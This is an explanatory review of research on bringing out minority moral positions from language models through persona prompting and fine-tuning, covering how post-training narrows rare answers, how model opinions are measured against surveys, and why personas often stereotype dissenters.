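# Eliciting minority moral positions from language models by persona prompting and fine-tuning

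## What does it mean for a minority moral position to be latent in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a large body of human writing, which contains many kinds of moral views, including some that few people hold. Chat assistants built from these models express a narrower range of views when they answer moral questions. Researchers have tried to bring out the missing views in two main ways. In persona prompting, they describe a person or group in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person or a member of that group. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples.

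Both lines of work bear on whether the training that makes an assistant removes minority moral positions or only stops the model from offering them unasked. A position is latent in a model if the model does not offer it unasked but something short of teaching brings it out. Take the view that killing animals for food is gravely wrong. An assistant that never mentions this view when someone asks for a recipe may still be able to argue for it well, or it may have lost the ability to do so, and its ordinary answers look the same in both cases. (A model's "opinion", in this literature, is a pattern of answers. The word implies no belief behind them.)

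### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how concentrated the random draws are on the most probable tokens. The choice of method strongly affects how often rare views appear. If a model gives the answer "gravely wrong" a probability of 4%, random draws will produce it about once in 25 tries, and greedy decoding will never produce it.

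A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it continues whatever text it receives. To get its answer to a moral question, a researcher has to write a text in which an answer would naturally come next, such as an interview or a survey form.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers based on these choices. They then adjust the language model towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language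 model to people's choices without a separate reward model.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty. For each possible answer to a prompt,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a base model gives one answer 80% and a minority answer 20%, so that the odds are 4 to 1. If the majority answer's reward is higher by an amount that makes β times the gap equal to 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 and the minority answer falls to roughly 3%. If β times the gap is 5, it falls below 0.2%. A modest preference among the people who made the comparisons can therefore push an answer almost out of sight. The formula never takes it quite to zero, though, and it treats each prompt on its own. It leaves open what the same model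 will do when the prompt asks for the minority answer.

A typical persona prompt asks the model to simulate an answer from a particular group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested a prompt of this kind for Democrats, and a richer one that added five similar survey questions with the group's actual answers. Fine-tuning towards a group's views changes the model itself, for instance by training it on answers that members of the group have given. Developers can use SFT and DPO for this as well as for making an assistant, because both are general techniques whose effect depends on the training examples.

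### Minority of what?

The word "minority" covers three different situations in this research, and a model can do well in one of them and badly in another.

A view can be rare in a whole society. In a May 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 4% of US adults called eating meat morally wrong, 41% called it morally acceptable and 54% said it was not a moral issue. These are the nearest survey figures for the example. The share who think killing animals for food is *gravely* wrong is probably smaller still, because that view is stronger.

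A view that is rare in the population can also be typical of a small group. Most members of an animal-rights organisation, for example, may well think that killing animals for food is gravely wrong. Researchers who use personas usually have this situation in mind, but they need to choose the group with care. In a YouGov poll, 7% of Americans identified as vegetarian. Among people who had ever been vegetarian, the most common reason was health (55%), followed by personal taste (38%). A model that answers "as a vegetarian" by talking about health can therefore be representing vegetarians accurately, so the persona is a poor way to elicit the moral view.

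Finally, a view can be a dissent within a group. A cattle rancher who has come to think that killing animals is gravely wrong dissents from other ranchers. A prompt describing such a rancher uses an incongruous persona, which combines a group with a stance less common in that group. A view that is rare in a group can still be common in society. For example, an animal-rights campaigner who thinks painless slaughter is acceptable holds a view that is unusual among campaigners but ordinary among Americans. A model that gives every campaigner the typical campaigner's opinion will match most of the group but misrepresent this one.

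John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for preserving dissent in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true. If it is mistaken, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Even a wholly true opinion becomes a prejudice in people who never hear it contested, and in time they lose their grasp of what it means. Mill thought it insufficient to learn opposing arguments from one's own teachers and wanted people to hear them from "persons who actually believe them", though he accepted an imagined devil's advocate where no real opponent existed. US law provides a well-known example of a dissent that later prevailed. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), seven Supreme Court justices upheld a Louisiana statute requiring separate railway coaches for white and black passengers. Justice Harlan alone dissented, writing that "Our Constitution is color-blind"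 and predicting that the ruling would prove as pernicious as the Dred Scott decision, which had denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans. His dissent had little influence for about half a century. In 1954 a unanimous Court rejected the doctrine of "separate but equal" in public education, as the National Archives' *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)* recounts. Harlan's dissent also treats the exclusion of Chinese people from citizenship as unremarkable, which fits Mill's point that unpopular opinions often mix truth with error. Most dissents are never vindicated, but only the first of Mill's four reasons depends on the dissenter being right.

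### Degrees of retrievability

A view can be "in" a model to different degrees. One useful measure is how much work it takes to elicit the view, and the table orders the possibilities from least work to most.

| Degree | What happens with the view that killing animals for food is gravely wrong |
|---|---|
| Offered by default | Asked about killing animals for food, with no perspective named, the model gives this view in at least some of its answers. |
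| Given on request | The model does not offer the view by default, but gives it when the prompt describes someone who holds it. |
| Recognised but not given | The request fails. Shown two answers and asked which of them expresses the view, the model still picks the right one. |
| Restored by brief training | Requests fail until a short round of training on some related task, which does not itself argue for the view. |
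| Available only once taught | The model gives the view only after training on material that states or defends it. |

A view is latent at the three degrees between "offered by default" and "available only once taught". Experimenters cannot tell these degrees apart by looking at a model's default behaviour, meaning its answers when the prompt names no perspective, so they separately measure in-context steerability, the model's ability to take up a perspective that the prompt supplies. In a similar case that Dierking and colleagues describe, an assistant might reasonably suggest a recipe with meat by default, provided that it adapts when it learns that the user is vegan.

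There is some evidence that brief training can restore a view without teaching it. Dierking and colleagues started from copies of Llama-3.1 that they had heavily trained to favour one side of various cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. These models could almost never follow instructions to answer from both sides of a question, or recognise which answer belonged to which side. The researchers then trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. On questions held back from training, both recognition and steerability (the ability to answer from either side when instructed) rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. This looks much more like recovering an ability than learning it from nothing. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may be transfer between two nearly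 identical tasks. The values were also broad cultural orientations that the models could express well before the one-sided training, which makes them easier cases than a moral view that appears in only a little of the training text.

The boundaries between the degrees are also less sharp than the table suggests, because prompts vary in how much of the view they supply. "Answer as an animal-rights campaigner" leaves the model to supply the campaigner's opinion, whereas "Answer as someone who thinks killing animals for food is gravely wrong" states the opinion, and a model needs very little to repeat it. A harder test would be whether the model can then give the reasons a real holder of the view would give, and apply them to cases the prompt never mentioned, such as eating eggs from backyard hens or culling deer. A prompt that includes several pages of argument has started to teach the model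 the view, even though the model's weights stay the same. Any claim that prompting "retrieved" a view should therefore include the prompt that was used.

### Three ways to read a model's opinion

To compare a model with a group of people, researchers need the model's opinion distribution, which is the share of its answers that falls on each option of a survey question. The three common ways to measure it can give very different results.

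One method is to read the token probabilities. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, and records the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token. This method is exact, takes little compute, and describes what the model would output, but it requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not offer. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), for example, covers a commercial model that does not expose them.

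Repeated sampling needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. This can take many draws, especially when an answer is rare. If a model gives an answer 4% of the time, there is about a 29% chance that it won't appear in 30 independent draws, and estimating its share to within one percentage point (with 95% confidence) takes about 1,500 draws. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) puts the requirement at thousands of calls per distribution, for a task with about 300 airports as possible answers. Meister and colleagues instead asked the model to write out 30 simulated answers in a single reply.

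The remaining method is to give the model the question and a description of the group, and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. These percentages can show that a model has information about a group that its own answers do not reflect. Meister and colleagues demonstrated this gap with a biased coin. When they told models the coin's probability of heads and asked them to simulate a flip, the token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The same models were much more accurate when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

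On survey questions, the answer a model rates most likely can depend on whether we use its stated percentages or its token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict the opinions of people in particular countries, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability. They also measured entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly. It averaged 0.77 for the human answers, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the stated percentages, and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the token probabilities.

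Token probabilities concentrate on one or two options, so they tend to hide a rare view. Stated percentages are somewhat too even, so they may overstate a rare view's support. A high stated percentage is also weak evidence that the model can use the view. A model may report that 4% of Americans object to eating meat and still be unable to write a decent paragraph on their behalf.

### Measuring the distance, and what the measure misses

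Distributional alignment is how closely a model's opinion distribution matches that of a human group. A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance. Take the difference between the two shares for each option, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |human share − model share|

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

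Suppose that 20% of people in some group answer that killing animals for food is gravely wrong and 80% answer that it is not. A model gives the first answer 4% of the time and the second 96%. Each share differs by 0.16, so the distance is 0.16. If a persona prompt raises the model's share for the first answer from 4% to 15%, the distance falls to 0.05, so the measure reflects the improvement. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's distance averaged 0.23 across groups and questions when it stated percentages and 0.55 when they read its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36.

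Suppose that only 5% of the group hold the view. A model that never voices it has a distance of 0.05, which looks excellent. A model that voices it 15% of the time has a distance of 0.10 and ranks lower, although it is the only one of the two that ever expresses the view. When a question has two options, the distance for a model that never voices a view equals the share of people who hold it, so leaving out a smaller minority adds less to the distance. Any model that overstates the view to more than twice its true share does worse than a silent one. Averaging makes the omission even harder to notice, because over a hundred questions, silence on one 5% view adds only 0.0005 to the score. Sampling error can be far larger than that. Meister and colleagues calculated that with 30 answers per question, even draws from the true human distribution would show an average distance of 0.115.

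Total variation measures how closely two distributions of answers match overall. It is useful for anyone simulating a survey, where overstating a view threefold is an error, but it doesn't show whether a rare view survives. To find that out, a researcher has to look at the rare answer by itself, checking both whether it appears unprompted and whether the model gives it when asked.

Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are also common measures. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so on an ordered scale it treats "strongly agree" as closer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree". Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and gives more weight to an answer that is missing from one of them. With only two options, Wasserstein distance equals total variation and has the same weakness. Jensen-Shannon divergence,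 calculated in bits, reverses the ranking in the 5% example, with about 0.025 for the model that omits the minority view and 0.021 for the one that overstates it. The difference is small, but the choice of measure could determine which model appears to serve a small minority better.

A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to the group. Liu and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct state percentages for each answer without naming a country in the prompt, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched those percentages. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers and the model's percentages both happened to be spread nearly evenly across the options.

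The choice of questions creates a further difficulty. Meister and colleagues drew their US political questions from a set on which demographic groups frequently disagree, and their international questions from those with the most disagreement between countries. This selection is sensible for testing whether a model can tell groups apart, but it tends to leave out questions on which nearly everyone in every group gives the same answer. A moral view that 4% of the population supports is most likely to turn up in those omitted questions.

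## How closely can a persona prompt bring a model to a group's moral opinions?

Persona prompts often succeed only partly. A prompt may move a model's answers too little towards a group's, or make them more extreme than the group's. It may also match the group's average while giving every simulated member the same opinion, hiding disagreement within the group. Researchers can check for these failures by comparing the model's answers with surveys, which record how many real people chose each answer.

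### Early studies with voters, Americans and Russians

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a method they called silicon sampling. They turned each person's answers in the American National Election Studies, a US election survey, into a short first-person description covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other traits. They gave GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, each description followed by the words "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability the model gave each main candidate's name. They did the same for 2012 and 2020.

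The candidate that GPT-3 rated more likely matched the respondent's reported vote 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Much of that accuracy probably came from the description in the prompt, which stated the person's party and ideology. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party, where random guessing would give about 50%. In a like-minded group, a model can also score very well by predicting the usual vote for everyone, even though it misses every dissenter. The correlation between simulated and real votes gives little credit for doing this. For liberals in 2016, GPT-3 agreed with the real votes 95% of the time, but the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.92 for the whole sample.

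In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried to steer nine models towards the opinions of 22 US groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans. They used 500 contentious questions from Pew Research Center's polls and three styles of prompt, which gave the group membership as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, stated it in a short biographical text, or told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's token probabilities and the group's real answers.

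Persona prompts moved most of the models modestly closer to the target group's opinions. The gains were about the same size for every group, so the groups that a model matched poorly at the start still trailed the others afterwards. The test was also generous, because for each question the researchers counted whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, and making that choice requires already having the survey results.

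In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an AI assistant built by Anthropic how someone from a named country would respond to survey questions. They used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, and tested six countries. By default, the assistant's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country such as China or Russia, the answers became most similar to that country's. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, the assistant still gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

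A persona prompt can improve a model's average match with a group and still produce a bad mismatch on a particular moral question. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The assistant gave that answer a probability of 0.8% without a country in the prompt and 73.9% with Russia in the prompt. The persona moved this probability in the right direction but more than twice as far as needed, from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. "Morally acceptable" was the most common answer among Russians, at 42%, but the assistant's simulated Russians gave it 0.5% of the time.

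Country labels carry some information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites C. Wang's analysis of the European Social Survey, which compared each country's average answer with the average from a model. Without country labels, the median correlation across questions was -0.03, so the model's averages did not indicate which countries scored higher. Adding the labels raised the median correlation to 0.52. However, this correlation measures only how well the model ranks countries, and would be the same if every simulated citizen of a country gave an identical answer.

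### Describing a group or showing its answers

These studies differ in their questions, prompts and measurements, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. Meister and colleagues built their benchmark to vary these choices separately.

The researchers began with three sets of questions. The first had 100 US survey questions, with the real answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The second had 100 international questions, with answers by country. For the third, they collected new data by asking 346 people how likely they would be to read books from a set of 235 after seeing a summary of each. They split these ratings by party and by gender.

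Next they varied the prompt. One version named no group, another asked for an answer from the group, and a third also gave the group's real answer percentages on the five most similar questions. They then measured each model's opinion distribution in the three ways described earlier and calculated its total variation distance from the group's real answers. The table averages these distances over all the groups, the three question sets and the two prompts that named a group, and lower is better.

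| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

When measured by token probabilities, all three models scored worse than an equal split across the options, which would score 0.363. Santurkar's team and Durmus's team also used token probabilities, so part of the misalignment they found may come from this method of measurement. But users get answers sampled from these probabilities, so the poor scores also reflect what the persona produces.

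Showing a model the group's answers worked better than describing the group, for every model except GPT-3.5. When rating books, models given only the word "Democrats" chose "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, while the figures for real Democrats were 33% and 12%. Showing the models five example answers greatly reduced this error. But the examples also provide some of the information the model is supposed to know already, so the improvement is weaker evidence about views latent in the model.

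Meister and colleagues also paid people to do the same task for the US and book questions. GPT-4's stated percentages were somewhat closer to the groups' actual answers, with an average distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the participants' guesses. Human guesses are a weak standard, though, because people are known to misjudge what the other political party thinks, and nobody would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

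### Moral questionnaires and everyday dilemmas

Researchers who study moral judgment often use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into five foundations: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Its questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged." In data that Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009, liberals cared most about harm and fairness, while conservatives gave the five foundations more equal weight.

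*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) gave statements from this research to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared their answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the 2009 study. The models answered with no persona, with a bare instruction to take a liberal or conservative perspective, or as a detailed character, such as a conservative 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The table shows the size of the average gap between models and people, in points on a six-point scale.

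| Foundation | Liberals: no persona | Liberals: label | Liberals: character | Conservatives: no persona | Conservatives: label | Conservatives: character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
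| Purity | 1.70 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.38 |

The liberal label moved the models much closer to real liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and almost closed the gap on purity. The conservative label had much less effect, and it left the models further from real conservatives on harm and loyalty than they were without a persona. The detailed conservative characters came closer on fairness but rated authority and purity about 1.4 points higher than real conservatives did. Their answers also varied little. On authority, the gap of 1.38 points equals 2.64 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about half a point for the people and characters combined, compared with 0.8 when the same calculation is done for the models without a persona.

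Some of these gaps may have causes other than ideology. The models tended to agree with whatever statement they received, which raises their scores on every foundation. The published prompt also uses a scale from 0 to 5, while the paper describes one from 1 to 6. The comparisons between prompts are therefore more reliable than the absolute distances between the models' scores and people's.

Liberal personas also did better in *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment* (Münker, 2024). Münker gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to seven open-weight models, each told to represent a politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative opinion. According to his figures for the US sample, the liberal persona brought all seven models closer to American liberals and roughly halved the average distance. The conservative persona brought only three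 models closer to American conservatives and moved the other four further away. The worst case was Llama 3 70B, whose distance rose from 0.86 to 1.50.

Münker also asked each question repeatedly. On an answer scale from 0 to 5, the average variance was 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 with the liberal one and 0.24 with the conservative one. Personas added a little variation, although Mixtral 8x7B gave nearly the same answers every time (a variance of 0.04 with the conservative persona). This variation between runs of one short prompt need not resemble the differences among actual conservatives, which arise from things the prompt never mentions, such as religion or upbringing.

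How far a persona prompt has to shift a model's answers also depends on the questions. In Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' data, the models with no persona were closer to conservatives than to liberals on authority and purity. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern with a different instrument. He asked 21 models, also without personas, to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios. Compared with a nationally representative US sample, most models judged violations of care and fairness more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. Larger models tended to differ more from the American average. A tendency to agree with statements could explain the conflict, since it would raise a model's authority score on a questionnaire but not its ratings of wrongness.

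Questionnaires show which option a model picks but not how it would argue. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. They used automatic classifiers to compare the emotional and moral tone of these tweets with that of real tweets by liberals and conservatives. Asking for a liberal or conservative viewpoint brought the emotions in the COVID-19 tweets closer to those of the intended group for 8 of 12 post-trained models. The models still matched neither side well, and their tone stayed closer to that of liberals. Base models hardly responded to the instruction, though the researchers acknowledged that better prompts might have worked.

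*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary moral life. It uses 131 accounts of relationship conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases on which human judges were evenly divided. Four models rated who was more to blame, using 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the poster least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the poster most. The paper notes that this fits earlier psychological findings of harsher judgment on the right.

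These shifts therefore go in a plausible direction, but nobody had asked real people with the same traits to judge the same 131 cases, so the size of the shifts can't be checked. The results for GPT-4o suggest that the variation was too narrow. People had divided evenly over these cases, but on a scale where 3 means equal blame, every persona group had an average below 3, including the most lenient. Changing the persona altered how much GPT-4o blamed the author, but never which side it blamed more on average.

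### What newer results show about variation

Better models have not clearly solved these problems. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) on data from 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. They described each respondent to the model using 14 traits, including age, religion, ethnicity and education, and generated 30 simulated versions of each. Nineteen of the questions asked whether something was justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and eight more concerned immigration. Putting all the questions in one prompt gave similar results to asking them in small batches. The figures below come from the single prompt.

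GPT-5.4's averages were moderately accurate. On the moral questions, they differed from the real mean by about a third of a standard deviation. The model was more permissive than Singaporeans about divorce (6.2 against 4.1) and homosexuality (4.2 against 3.4), and stricter about fraud and theft. The study had no condition without personas, so we can't tell how much the personas changed the model's answers.

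The variation was much less realistic. Over all 27 questions, the simulated answers had on average only 23% of the spread of the real ones. On the death penalty, the simulated average was fairly close to the real one, at 5.3 against 4.7, but the standard deviation was 0.7, compared with 3.0 among real Singaporeans. Mild views in the middle had mostly replaced firm views on either side. The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had 66% of the real spread.

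The simulated answers to seven of the moral questions did not vary. One of these questions was about claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled. The real average was 2.5, so a fair number of Singaporeans must think this is sometimes justifiable, but all 60,360 simulated answers were "never justifiable". A minority moral position had disappeared from a sample built from detailed descriptions of real people, which the error of 0.69 standard deviations in the average does not convey.

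Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked more closely at how this happens, mainly with the older GPT-4o. They tested 100 combinations of persona and question, asking each 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Real people who share a race, sex, age, education, income and party still disagree with one another. If each persona always gives the same answer, any variation in the simulated sample has to come from differences between personas.

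Pooled answers from 100 personas on each of 100 Pew questions had an average distance of 0.46 from real US opinion. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentages, without personas, gave 0.22. This direct estimate was still closer when the personas were chosen to match the people who had answered each question. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options between calls reduced the personas' error by 21%. However, that variation comes from changes in the prompt, so it could bring the totals closer to the survey without matching rare answers to the kinds of people who hold them.

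### Could a match come from knowing the polls?

The main objection to the more successful results is that the models' training text may well include the findings of Pew and the World Values Survey, which are published and reported in the news. A model trained on news reports of what most Republicans think about abortion can give the right average for a Republican persona. It might still do badly on a question that no pollster has asked, and on the reasons and exceptions that a poll leaves out.

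The 2020 election offers a partial test, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and so could not have included 2020 polls. Argyle and colleagues found that the model's agreement with individual votes was at least as high for 2020 as for the earlier elections. Its estimate of the overall result was further off than for 2012 or 2016, with an average probability of 0.47 for a Trump vote when 41% of respondents reported one. (The descriptions for 2020 also lacked two traits, so the comparison between years is not exact.) These results are what one would expect if GPT-3 had learned stable links between people's traits and their parties but had no information about the 2020 race. But it could have learned those links from older polls, and predicting people's votes from their party takes little knowledge.

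The book ratings provide another indirect test. Meister and colleagues collected them for the benchmark, so the models could not have seen the results. Naming a group helped less with books than with the Pew questions, which fits the objection, but people who did the same task also found the books harder, and they had presumably not memorised Pew's tables. Both people and models can probably infer less from party about someone's taste in books than about their politics. The human ratings were also noisy, with only about 18 per book from each group, which limits how closely any method could match them.

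Evidence also suggests that published polls in a model's training text are not enough to make its personas accurate. The Singaporean data were public years before GPT-5.4 appeared, yet its personas still missed the real answers on benefit fraud and divorce by a wide margin. GPT-4o's stated percentages for Pew questions were also far more accurate than those its personas produced. Knowledge of published polls may well explain accurate stated percentages, but it does much less to make a persona's own answers accurate. A direct test would be to survey a group on new moral questions after a model's training cutoff, then compare the persona's accuracy on those with its accuracy on similar older questions. None of these studies did that, so it is unclear how much of the match on averages comes from the polls.

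## Do personas express a minority's views or a stereotype of them?

A persona can match a group's survey answers without answering as its members would. Most survey questions concern attitudes that everyone associates with the group. People of all parties know that American conservatives tend to favour gun rights, so a model can answer correctly from what conservatives write or from what others write about them. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon et al., 2025) calls a persona shallow if the model answers as an outsider thinks a member would. A shallow persona may do well on gun rights but badly on matters that outsiders misjudge, such as the reasons members give or what they think of their opponents.

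Stereotypes are worst for people who disagree with their own group, because they assign these people a view they don't hold. Such people are common. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found in Pew data that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. If the ten beliefs were independent, a dissent rate of only about 6% on each would be enough to produce that figure. A model that always gave the typical view could then be right for about 94% of people on each question but wrong on at least one question for nearly half of all people.

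### Asking for a dissenter

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could write on behalf of such people. Each persona combined a stance with a group from one of three pairs (liberals and conservatives, men and women, Black and white Americans). For each pair, they chose the 20 relevant stances on which the two groups differed most in Pew's surveys. They then used Pew's data to classify each persona as congruous if the stance is more common in the group (a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants) or incongruous if it is less common (a liberal who supports higher military spending).

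The researchers asked seven models to write statements that the persona would agree with and other people would not. They described each persona in two ways, with the group first or the stance first, and added a version that gave only the stance. The models wrote 50 statements for each version, 105,000 in total. GPT-4 then classified each statement by which of two opposing stances it supported. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its classifications agreed closely with those of human annotators. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance. Because GPT-4 had to choose a side, statements unrelated to the stance would score about 50%.

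| Subject of the stance | Stance alone | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. Comparing incongruous personas with prompts that gave only the stance is more informative about whether the views are latent. The models supported the requested political stance in about 92% of their statements when the prompt named no group, but in 76% when it added a group that usually disagrees with that stance. The stances were the same in both cases, so the models were able to express them, but adding the group made them less likely to. They sometimes wrote the group's usual opinion despite an explicit instruction to take the other side.

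The gap varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics but showed almost no gap on race or gender. Tulu 2 7B, a small model, fell from 90.0% to 63.8% on politics. These are poor results for an easy task, because the prompt states the opinion and the model only has to write a sentence in its favour. But real dissenters often concede something to their own side, and a statement that did so at length could have counted as a failure.

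Preference training made the models easier to steer, but it also came with narrower answers. Among the models built on Llama 2, average steerability was 81.1% with supervised fine-tuning, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF. Liu and colleagues also measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between statements written from the same prompt, and reported losses of up to 58.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.186, compared with 0.535 for Tulu 2 70B with supervised fine-tuning alone, but those two models differ in many ways besides preference training. The DPO version of Tulu 2 70B is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.478, a loss of 11%, and was better at incongruous political personas (81.5% against 75.6%). So preference training can make a dissenting stance easier to obtain while reducing the variety of arguments the model gives for it.

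A model's default opinions, as measured by its survey answers, barely predicted which opinions a user could get from it. Models were easier to steer towards the stance they had chosen in a multiple-choice test than towards the opposing one only 51.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Newer evidence on incongruous personas

All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the later evidence comes from different tasks. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the same question. It gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a short description of a real Pew respondent, such as a liberal with an income of at least $100,000, and asked them to predict that person's answers. It counted a case as incongruous if the respondent's answer differed from the most common answer in the group, which was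 true of 60.7% of its 9,106 cases.

The QuirkyMind method leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains small components added to it. It represents the description both as text and as a single vector that summarises its meaning. Training alternates between two goals. The first is to move the model's internal state towards a representation of the person's real answer and away from the other options. The second is to make the model more likely to write that answer.

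On incongruous cases, Mistral's accuracy rose from 26.8% with a plain prompt to 38.2% with QuirkyMind, and Qwen's rose from 27.8% to 36.5%. But congruous cases improved by at least as much, from 28.5% to 40.6% for Mistral and from 29.3% to 39.8% for Qwen. The method therefore seems to help with predicting people in general, and the gap between typical members and dissenters grew slightly. (The paper's Llama figures for politics are inconsistent, at 48.4% overall but 17.9% and 12.3% for the two subsets, so they are best left aside.)

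The low starting accuracy also has a simpler explanation than stereotyping. Knowing that someone is liberal and well paid does not reveal which liberal opinions that person rejects, so a human reader would fail too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt stated the dissenting opinion, and the models still sometimes wrote the opposite.

Much stronger models also behave in ways that look stereotyped. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave Republican and Democratic personas briefing material and compared their attitude shifts with those of humans. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from humans on questions about the opposing party, and in the same direction but too far on the same questions about their own party. Gemini's personas were close to the human result for the opposing party but moved in the opposite direction for their own. The paper attributes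 this to GPT-5.1 following a stereotype of hostility to opponents and Gemini following a stereotype of loyalty to one's own side. This is plausible, but an explanation that fits two opposite patterns is hard to test, and the results may partly reflect unstable answers.

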